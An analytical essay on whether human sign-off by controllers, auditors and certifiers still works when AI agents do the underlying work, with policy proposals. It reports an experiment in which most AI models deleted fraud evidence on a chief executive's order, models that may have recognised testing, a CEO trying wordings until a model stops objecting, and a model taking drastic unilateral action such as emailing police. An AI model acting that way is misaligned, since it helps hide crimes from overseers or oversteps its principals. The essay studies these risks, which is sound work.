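Suppose Larkmoor Health still had a conventional staff. At the end of the quarter, the warehouse manager would confirm the stock count. A regional controller, who keeps the accounts for part of the company, would compare the sales figures with the shipments. She would then sign a statement that her region's accounts were complete and that she knew of no fraud or side agreements with customers. The corporate controller would collect these statements, ask about anything unusual, and sign one for the whole company. The chief financial officer and the chief executive would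 sign last.

Because the regional controller signs her own statement, she also has a reason to object if someone has pressed her to book a sale early. She can refuse to sign, or sign with an exception such as "I could not confirm the March sales to one distributor." A chief financial officer who has read that exception can't truthfully claim to have known of no problem.

Human chains of this kind have often failed. At WorldCom in 2000 and 2001, mid-level accountants made false entries on orders from above, even though they had objected and considered resigning. But in 2002 the company's own head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team exposed the fraud by finding the entries and taking them to the board's audit committee.

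If AI agents replace Larkmoor's managers, one agent records sales from the shipping data, another reconciles the totals, and a third produces a statement that every reconciliation is complete. A fourth condenses forty such statements into one page with every box green. The chief financial officer's knowledge then depends on the agents being set up as she believes, on nobody having secretly changed their instructions, and on the summarizing agent passing on whatever the others found.

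For honest mistakes, using AI agents may be an improvement. Human managers sometimes hide an error to protect a bonus, and agents with no bonus don't have that reason. The agents can also reconcile the accounts every night instead of once a quarter.

But if the chief executive tells the agents to treat sales to a company he secretly owns as ordinary sales, each statement can be correct under the rule the agents received, and the page will still be green. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when decision rules move out of formal systems and into instructions for AI agents, where they may have no owner, version history or record of testing. The article is theoretical and offers no data, but the concept fits the chief financial officer's problem well, because the most important fact about the accounts might be in a prompt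 she has never seen.

Using many AI agents adds little protection against fraud. Suppose a false sales figure needs the knowing help of 12 employees, and each has a 10 percent chance of warning the chief financial officer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one warns her is 72 percent. Twelve copies of the same AI model with the same instructions will probably all react alike, so her chance of a warning stays close to 10 percent. If the model reliably reported fraud, she would hear about it nearly every time. But the chief executive could privately test different wordings until one drew no objection from the model.

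### What agents do when told to protect the company

How much the chief financial officer loses therefore depends on how AI agents behave when a leader asks them to hide something. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an influential 2025 study, Anthropic tested whether AI agents would turn against the companies that used them. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, instead tested whether agents would act against the law to serve a company.

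He gave 16 AI models a fictional job monitoring staff messages at a cryptocurrency firm. He told them to protect the firm's profits and follow the chief executive's authority, and allowed them to delete messages to shield the firm from liability. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and planned to tell federal investigators. The employee then seemed to have come to serious harm, and the chief executive asked each model to delete that employee's messages.

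Each of the 16 models ran through the scenario ten times. Twelve complied in at least half their runs, and seven of those complied every time. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, usually after writing explicitly that it pointed to fraud or violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied.

One scenario can't establish how often agents would do this in real companies, especially as Rivasseau adjusted it during early trials to bring out the behaviour. The models that refused may also have recognized that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4 described the scenario as an evaluation every time he asked, though he acknowledges that the question may have suggested this. He ran the experiment in January 2026, and several of the developers have since released newer models.

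Even within the experiment, newer models were not consistently better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied every time, while its later GPT-5.2 refused every time and tried to get help for the employee. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied in nine runs out of ten, almost as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Small changes in wording also affected whether the models complied. In the early trials, GPT-4.1 refused if the chief executive openly mentioned murder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied if the signs of harm were subtle. Accounting fraud is rarely as explicit as a mention of murder. A request to record a sale in March instead of April can be innocent, so an agent that reliably refuses to cover up violence might still help with false accounts.

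A refusal also helps the signer only if the signer hears of it. The four models that always refused did so in 40 runs, but they tried to alert anyone else in only 15. In the other 25, the agent declined or told the chief executive that it would not comply. The chief executive can then switch to another model, and the chief financial officer may never learn of the request.

Some models have gone further than refusing. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 frequently took drastic action, including emailing the media and the police, in tests that combined flagrant wrongdoing with instructions to show initiative. A company has good reason not to want an agent that does this on weak evidence. The chief financial officer needs only an agent that lists the disputed sale as an exception in the statement it gives her.

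### An audit file that AI gathered

An audit partner depends on junior colleagues much as a chief executive depends on controllers. In a conventional audit, associates ask the client's bank to confirm its balances, match invoices to contracts and deliveries, count stock, and question the client's staff. They write up what they did, and the partner reads the important parts and asks about them. An associate can also mention things that the standard forms don't cover, such as a warehouse manager who became nervous when someone asked to see the back room.

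Suppose AI agents instead collect Larkmoor's records, match them, ask Larkmoor's own AI about the differences, and draft the memos. The partner's opinion then depends on whether Larkmoor supplied complete records, what the agents treated as an exception, and whether the memos describe work the agents did.

*The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, warns that an invented audit memo looks exactly like a real one. It also reports that the acting chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board warned in December 2025 that overreliance on AI threatens auditors' professional skepticism. A partner who takes the time can guard against invented memos by checking a sample of memos against the underlying records.

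AI makes it harder to detect records that the client fabricated. A client that invented sales used to have to forge a contract, a delivery note and a plausible exchange of emails for each one. This took a lot of work, and a mistake could expose the fraud. Larkmoor's AI could produce thousands of matching sets overnight, and the auditor's AI would compare them and correctly report that they agreed.

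Evidence from outside the company is much better protection than tests of the company's own records. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts could not be found. Its auditor had reportedly relied for years on documents and screenshots from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. Testing Wirecard's own records, however thoroughly, would not have made up for failing to check with the bank.

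### What AI lets a signer catch

Auditors have traditionally tested samples because nobody could check everything. Suppose Larkmoor has a million transactions in a year and 50 are fake. A random sample of 100 has about a 0.5 percent chance of including any of the fakes. Auditors improve their odds by picking out large or unusual transactions, but a careful fraudster keeps the fake ones small and ordinary.

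AI can test all one million. If it recognizes 60 percent of the 50 fakes, it will flag 30, and even one may lead the auditor to the rest. This is a very large improvement over sampling, but AI also weakens the partner's contact with the client.

Much of the work then falls on whoever reviews the flags. If the AI also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the genuine transactions, the auditor will receive about 1,030 flags, only 3 percent of them correct. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 170 hours. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. An auditor who has dismissed 200 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag too quickly.

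AI has helped professionals find more problems while they use it. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which physicians found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients when they used AI and in 46.6 percent when they did not. Even the experts improved significantly. A patient whose physician always uses AI may therefore be better off even if the physician's unaided skill has declined somewhat.

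AI may also catch errors in other AI's work that people miss. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in medical notes written by three AI products, cites a comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent of the same notes. A vendor produced that comparison, and a reviewer that flags more errors may also raise more false alarms. But in *One note in three* itself, physicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that AI had found, in two samples. One of the paper's authors did most of this checking, so it was not fully independent.

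Courts could use similar help with debt cases like the one against Daniel Bock. If a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, and someone at the court has to check that the papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), from Stanford, describes four cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as missing evidence or a lawsuit filed after the deadline. Its estimates suggest that one court may enter many hundreds of mistaken judgments a year. The researchers expect debt buyers to use AI to file more cases, and want to give expert reviewers an AI tool too.

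### A separate AI as the signer's checker

Larkmoor's chief financial officer could do the same and ask a second AI to check the first one's work. There is some direct evidence that this helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

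Half the physicians also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They had also received a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and the trial can't separate the reminder's effect from that of the traffic light.

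The errors in this trial were in the text that the checking models read, but a concealed fraud may leave no error there. If the chief financial officer's checker sees only the ledger that Larkmoor's AI wrote, it can find wrong sums and inconsistent entries, but it will miss false sales that are recorded consistently. It needs bank records and replies from customers to find those, and the agents' instructions and logs to discover that someone told them to hide a transaction.

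A signer with access to the logs could know more about AI agents than she ever did about human staff. Two managers can meet in a car park, agree on a fraud and leave no trace, but an instruction to an AI agent exists as text as soon as someone gives it. A checker could read every instruction at Larkmoor from the past quarter and list the ones that changed how the agents recorded sales. This works only if the company keeps complete logs and the chief executive can't edit them.

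Who controls the checker matters as much as how accurate it is. If the chief executive chooses it, pays for it and writes its instructions, he can weaken it as easily as he can redirect the agents it checks. A checker that the chief financial officer obtained from an outside supplier would be harder for him to influence. It might still miss the same problems as the agents if both came from the same developer or were trained on similar data.

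An AI checker could also make the signer less careful. She might see its approval and stop reading, which would shift automation bias from the first AI to the second. This does little harm if the checker is almost always right about the problem she is meant to catch. But if it checks arithmetic very well and misses concealed orders, it can do a lot of harm, because its approval will reassure her about both.

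### Honest errors and concealed plans

Whether AI improves or weakens a signer's judgment depends largely on the kind of problem the signature is meant to stop. The invented figures in this table illustrate how AI can improve a signer's judgment of one kind of problem while weakening it for another.

| Who does the work | Honest errors in 10,000 files | Share the signer catches | Errors in signed files | Concealed frauds noticed, out of 100 |
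|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 500 | 50% | 250 | 50 |
| Compliant AI | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| Compliant AI and a separate checker | 100 | 60% | 40 | 30 |

Far fewer honest errors get through with compliant AI than with human staff. The signer has become much less vigilant and catches only one error in ten, but the AI makes very few. The share of files that go out with an error is the share that contain one multiplied by the fraction the signer misses. With human staff, that is 5 percent times one half, or 2.5 percent. An AI that errs in fewer than 2.5 percent of files does better even if the signer catches nothing.

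The AI's accuracy should outweigh automation bias where the AI is much more reliable than the people it replaces and its failures are ordinary. Routine prescription renewals and structural calculations for standard warehouses may reach that point fairly soon. Automation bias and lost skill should matter more when a case differs from the AI's previous ones, as with an unusual soil or a new kind of financial contract. The AI's usual error rate is then a poor guide, and the signer has become used to trusting the AI.

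Accuracy doesn't reduce the number of leaders who want to commit fraud. In the table, the signer with human staff notices half the frauds, partly because someone below her objects or lets something slip. With compliant AI, she has to find them in records controlled by the leader committing the fraud. A separate checker catches some of the frauds she would otherwise miss, and it could do better than human staff if it had outside records and complete logs.

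The fifth premise is therefore weakest for signers such as auditors and certifying officers, who have to notice fraud by a company's leaders. It holds better for an engineer checking whether a roof is strong enough, because the engineer can test the structure directly, whatever the developer intended.

Companies can count honest errors, but they seldom know how many frauds a signer would have noticed. Larkmoor could truthfully report that errors in its signed files had fallen from 250 to 90 and that its signers now contributed almost nothing to the result. Its directors might take that as a reason to give the signers less time, just when the signers had become the only people left who might notice a fraud.

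## Rules that could keep refusal possible

A legal cap on how many files one person may sign in a day would limit how far Larkmoor's directors could cut their signers' time per file. American law already sets such a cap for people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. In the 1980s some laboratories rushed this work and missed cancers, so Congress told regulators to limit how many slides one person may examine. An examiner may now look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows nearly five minutes for each.

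Ralph Gulko, the New Jersey collection attorney, reviewed 673 complaints in one day. A cap of 40 a day per attorney would have allowed 12 minutes for each, and his firm would have needed 17 attorneys to handle the same number. At $200 an hour, each review would have cost $40. A cap also restricts dishonest signers without anyone having to identify them. A cap of 30 projects a year per engineer would limit the ten dishonest engineers in the earlier example to a total of 300 seals a year, however much AI sped up their work.

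But a signer with enough time may not use it. Someone could approve 40 complaints in three minutes and spend the rest of the day on other things. Organizations will also ask for higher caps once machines do part of the work. American regulators already count some smears as half a slide toward the cap if a machine has picked out the areas to examine.

### Planted errors under a regulator's control

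Planted errors can show whether signers use the time they have, but leaders who run this test can misuse the results. A licensing board could run it instead by slipping defective files into Larkmoor's queue, withdrawing any that a signer approved, and keeping the results from management. Some of the files should show signs of a bad purpose, such as five lawsuits in one week against people organizing a union.

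This would be expensive because the board would need realistic files and access to the company's systems. A planted prescription could also harm a patient if it reached one. The rules on cervical smears include a cheaper version, a yearly test of ten slides, but the people who examine slides know when they are being tested, so it measures their skill better than their daily habits.

### Writing down a judgment before seeing the AI's

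An auditor who forms her own view before she reads the AI's answer should be less prone to automation bias. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a procedure based on this idea in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*. Suppose she must decide whether Larkmoor is likely to survive the coming year. She first records her conclusion, the evidence behind it and her confidence, from 0 to 100 percent. The screen shows the AI's recommendation only after she has done this, with a source for each claim and a list of missing information. She rates how far she agrees, notes any evidence that she or the AI missed, explains where her reasoning differs, and signs a final conclusion. The file keeps both her initial and final conclusions.

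Nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves accountants' judgment. Huang and colleagues report only software checks and an exercise in which two people classified 20 invented cases in largely the same way. Every participant in the trial they outline would record a first estimate, so the trial couldn't show whether that step helps. They also warn that an auditor may cling to a mistaken first estimate or treat the form as a formality. In a 2021 experiment they draw on, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, so signers with a quota to meet would presumably look for shortcuts.

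The first answer could also help an investigator. If the auditor wrote that revenue looked invented, then signed a clean opinion after a call from the chief executive, an inspector could ask what changed her mind. Signers who foresee that question may keep their first answer vague. The procedure does not protect against fabricated records, because the auditor would base her first answer on the same file as the AI.

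### Recording who released the work

The prison warden in O'Keefe and colleagues' story forged an approval. This would be harder in a system that releases work only after a named, authorized person approves it on record. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) sets out such a system, which divides a project into small units and assigns each one a rule for accepting AI output. Some units need only an automatic check against a fixed specification. For units that need human judgment, the record must show who decided, what authority they had, what the AI contributed, what evidence the person consulted and why they accepted the output.

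Tan tried the framework on a 17-unit structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's shape passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there was too little evidence that the simulation was fine-grained enough to trust them, so the framework referred them to an engineer instead of passing them. This is a useful way to direct a signer's limited attention, but it was a single case run by the framework's own author. Whoever assigns the units can also decide which ones no human sees.

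The framework guarantees that an authorized person accepted the work, but not that the work is right. As Tan writes, "Human authority does not imply human correctness." Recorded release therefore protects well against forgery but does little to prevent rubber-stamping. The Ally team leader who signed 400 affidavits a day could have recorded his name, his authority and a stock reason on each one.

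### Showing that a professional can still work unaided

If AI makes everyone's work look equally good, clients can't tell which professionals could still catch its mistakes. Bauer cites Galdin and Silbert's study of an online labour market, in which, once language models could write applications, the applications lost nearly all their power to predict who would complete a job successfully. Bauer proposes that clients rely instead on a professional's promise to pay when something goes wrong, since that promise costs a skilled professional less than an unskilled one.

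In the model, the expected cost of the promise for each case is

θ × π × (1 − ρ) × Λ.

Here π is the rate at which the AI fails, ρ is the chance that the professional rescues a failed case, θ is the chance that the client can prove the fault, and Λ is what the professional then actually has to pay. Suppose the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, clients can prove half of the unrescued failures, and the professional would have to pay the promised $100,000 for each one proved. A professional who rescues 90 percent of failures expects to pay $500 per case, while one who rescues 40 percent expects to pay $3,000. If clients will pay $1,000 extra for the promise, only the more skilled professional gains by making it.

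The law limits when a professional's promise to pay can reveal skill. If the promised sum is so small that suing costs more than it recovers, the promise is worthless and unskilled professionals can make it too. If the sum is very large, a court may strike it down as a penalty, or the professional may go bankrupt before paying. The "institutional window" in the paper's title is the range between these limits. Pooled insurance can eliminate that range. In England's National Health Service, for example, providers share the cost of negligence claims, and Bauer's model treats their premiums as unrelated to individual skill.

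Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, uses published figures in the model and doesn't claim to have estimated its effects. On those figures, radiologists would have to handle 92 percent of cases themselves to keep their skill, and software developers 75 percent. A company that adopted AI to save labour would probably not accept either requirement.

A liability promise is also of limited use against dishonest leaders. Patients want a physician who can catch the AI's errors, but a chief executive who plans to report fake revenue wants an auditor who can't, and might choose one because its promise is weak. The promise would have to be made to investors or a regulator instead. A licensing board could also directly test whether professionals can catch errors, as airlines test pilots with simulated emergencies. Auditors, for example, might spend two days a year on sample files without AI,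 which would take up roughly 1 percent of their working time.

### Who chooses and pays the signer

The best evidence for independent appointment comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less.

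All these changes were introduced at once, so the experiment can't show how much independent pay would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a company's chance of surviving the year. But the result suggests that much of what looks like poor judgment is a response to who pays.

If the SEC assigned Larkmoor's auditor and paid the fee from a levy on listed companies, Larkmoor could not shop for a favorable opinion or dismiss a firm that refused to sign. It might also get an auditor who knew little about online medicine. The larger risk is that pressure would shift to the assigning body. A government that controlled it could send compliant auditors to its friends and hostile ones to its critics. Random assignment from a list that a separate body maintains would reduce that risk.

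### Notice and protection when someone refuses

Leaders find it easier to ask for another signature if nobody outside hears about the refusal. In the earlier example, where nine signers in ten refused but only one refuser in five told a regulator, the leader got a signature before a report about 36 percent of the time. If every refuser had to tell the regulator and all of them obeyed, the figure would fall to 10 percent, because the first refusal would be reported. If only half obeyed, it would be about 18 percent.

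A notice sent by the signer to a regulator would be harder for a company to suppress than the disclosure the company already makes when it changes auditors. Such notices couldn't cover every refusal, since physicians decline requests for drugs every day and a regulator couldn't read that many notices. A narrower rule could require notice when a signer suspects a crime, or when an organization replaces the signer soon after a refusal. Attorneys would need an exception to their duty of confidentiality, and clients might then tell them less.

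Reporting a refusal also puts the signer at greater risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids public companies from punishing employees for reporting suspected fraud, but Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that employees who claimed retaliation won only 3.6 percent of initial decisions and 6.5 percent of appeals in the law's first three years. Some of those claims were surely weak, and win rates like these don't include settlements.

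Refusing would cost the chief financial officer in the earlier example $900,000. If she cared only about money, she would refuse once she expected to recover more than $300,000 of that, because her remaining loss would be smaller than the expected penalty for signing. A 6.5 percent chance of recovering everything is worth only $58,500. A rule that kept paying her salary until a court decided would offset much more of her loss. But a poor signer could also use that rule to become hard to dismiss by refusing something, so courts would need a quick way to reject groundless refusals.

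### Europe's Qualified Person

The European Union gives several of these features to the Qualified Person, who must certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person available at all times. A Qualified Person normally needs four years of university study in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry, and two years of practical experience in testing medicines. The manufacturer must provide the facilities the person needs, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces the person unexpectedly. The person records each certification in a register that must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

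The European Commission's guidance on the role, *Annex 16* (2015), makes a refusal hard to bypass. A batch must stay in quarantine until a Qualified Person certifies it, and physical or electronic safeguards should prevent early release. Only a Qualified Person of the manufacturer or importer described in the medicine's marketing authorization may certify it. Larkmoor could not send a rejected batch to an outside Qualified Person over the weekend, as it might send rejected plans to an outside engineer. But it could ask a second Qualified Person on its own staff to certify the batch. The duty to notify the regulator covers replacing a Qualified Person but not overruling one this way.

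A Qualified Person can rely largely on checks done by others. Under the guidance, the Qualified Person must personally ensure three things, mostly legal formalities such as the entry in the register. They are also responsible for 21 others, including supplier audits, test results and investigations of anything unusual, but may delegate these to trained staff or outside firms. They should have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. At a factory run by AI, a Qualified Person could therefore end up in much the same position as an audit partner with an AI-written file.

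The role also lacks some of the proposed protections. Neither document caps the number of batches one person may certify or requires planted errors. The manufacturer selects and pays its Qualified Person, and a licence holder with the right qualifications may fill the role themselves. Professional rules add a few protections. In Britain, which has kept the role since leaving the EU, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2024* (2024) requires Qualified Persons to decline batches of products they lack the experience or knowledge to judge.

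There is little evidence on how well Qualified Persons perform. In 2018 European regulators recalled batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, because an ingredient from a Chinese supplier contained a probable carcinogen. Qualified Persons had certified affected medicines for years because their certificates covered compliance with the approved specification, which did not require testing for that substance.

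The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice) received replies from 413 of nearly 1,800 members. Of these, 44 percent would be prepared to certify a batch after regulators had declared one of its manufacturing sites non-compliant, if this would avoid a shortage. That may be the right choice when patients have no other source of a critical medicine. But the answers suggest that an emergency can persuade many signers to approve a batch despite a known problem, which gives a leader who wants a signature a strong reason to describe the situation as an emergency.

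The EU has been rewriting these rules. The European Parliament completed the final legislative step in late November 2026, but the 2001 directive will still apply for about two more years, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

### Whether a human check makes a bad system look safe

The case for all these rules depends on a human check doing at least some good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that such checks can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He found little evidence that people can reliably correct an algorithm's errors, and considerable evidence that they can't. The promise of oversight then gives officials a false sense of security about systems they might otherwise reject, and it lets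 vendors and policymakers escape responsibility for the harm those systems cause. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

His argument applies well to batch approval. When a physician approves 300 AI-written prescriptions with one click, patients might be safer if a regulator tested the AI properly and no physician signed off.

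One reply is that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that a human may also be there to slow a process down or to bear responsibility, and that the law should design the role for its purpose. A physician who misses most of an AI's mistakes might still refuse an order to prescribe the most profitable drug to everyone. Green's evidence is mainly about mistakes, so it doesn't show how often people would refuse such orders. But a legislature that assumed signers would refuse, without testing them, would repeat the error he describes.

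Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that European rules often provide the appearance of human oversight without the substance. They would keep human oversight but want lawmakers to define oversight, intervention and review more clearly, and researchers to test when human input helps. They also criticize the assumption that a human decision is better just because a human made it.

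Green's argument is strong if the legislature would replace the signature with independent tests of the AI. If it would require nothing in its place, a weak signer may be better than none. Legislatures can also require both a signature and independent checks, as they do for public companies, whose auditors sign the accounts and face inspections themselves.

### AI built to refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders, which would give the AI itself some of the power to refuse. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this is legally awkward because legal duties fall on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so strictly speaking it has no law to break. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds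 of people at once or erase their own memories, and no human does anything comparable. That test also wouldn't work for laws written only for AI.

O'Keefe would therefore give AI agents legal duties without rights. One advantage is that an AI agent could then commit a legal wrong, so victims could use the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. This would make it harder for a company to leave the human signer with all the blame. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a possible model in Spanish law for an actor that has duties without full legal personality, and treats the technical constraints separately.

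The technical problem looks harder, since most models in Rivasseau's experiment would delete evidence for a chief executive. Developers can train newer models to refuse more often, but a model that refuses during tests may still comply in ordinary use.

| | Human signer | AI built to refuse illegal orders |
|---|---|---|
| Acts it could stop | Only those that need the signature | Any illegal step the AI would have to carry out |
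| Lawful but harmful orders | Can decline, though professional duty may not require it | Carries them out |
| Information | The file, and whatever people or records reveal | Often the leader's actual instruction |
| Outside control | Licensing boards and courts | The developer, and regulators if the law requires testing |
| Leaders' ways round it | Find another signer | Switch or retrain the model, or split the order into innocent-looking parts |
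| Spread of mistakes | Signers differ | Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake |

AI of this kind could act as a check on many decisions that signers never see. If Larkmoor's chief executive told it to cut union organizers' shifts as punishment, it could refuse, even though the order would need no signature. It would still sell at a loss to ruin a competitor if the law allowed that, and an auditor would have no say in either decision.

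The main weakness of relying on AI models to refuse is that the people they are meant to check may control them. If a chief executive can switch models by changing a setting, replacing a model that refuses is easier than finding a new auditor, so the law would have to restrict which models a company may use. That would require great trust in developers. If a developer's own leaders were behind a plan that its model would refuse to carry out, they could train the model to comply, which they couldn't do with an outside auditor.

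Human sign-off and AI refusal could work much better together if the signer knew what the AI had refused. Suppose a chief executive gives 100 illegal orders, each of which will later need a signature. The AI refuses 70, and each time he switches to a model that complies. The signer isn't told about the refusals, and she notices and stops 10 of the 100 orders. If the law required the AI to send her every refusal and she acted on 80 percent of them, she would stop 56 of those 70 orders. At her earlier rate, she would also stop about 3 of the other 30, for a total of about 59.

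The signer might also come to treat the AI's silence as approval and check only the orders it refused. If the AI refused 70 orders, she would still stop 56, but if it refused only 10, she would stop 8, fewer than the 10 she would have noticed without the AI.
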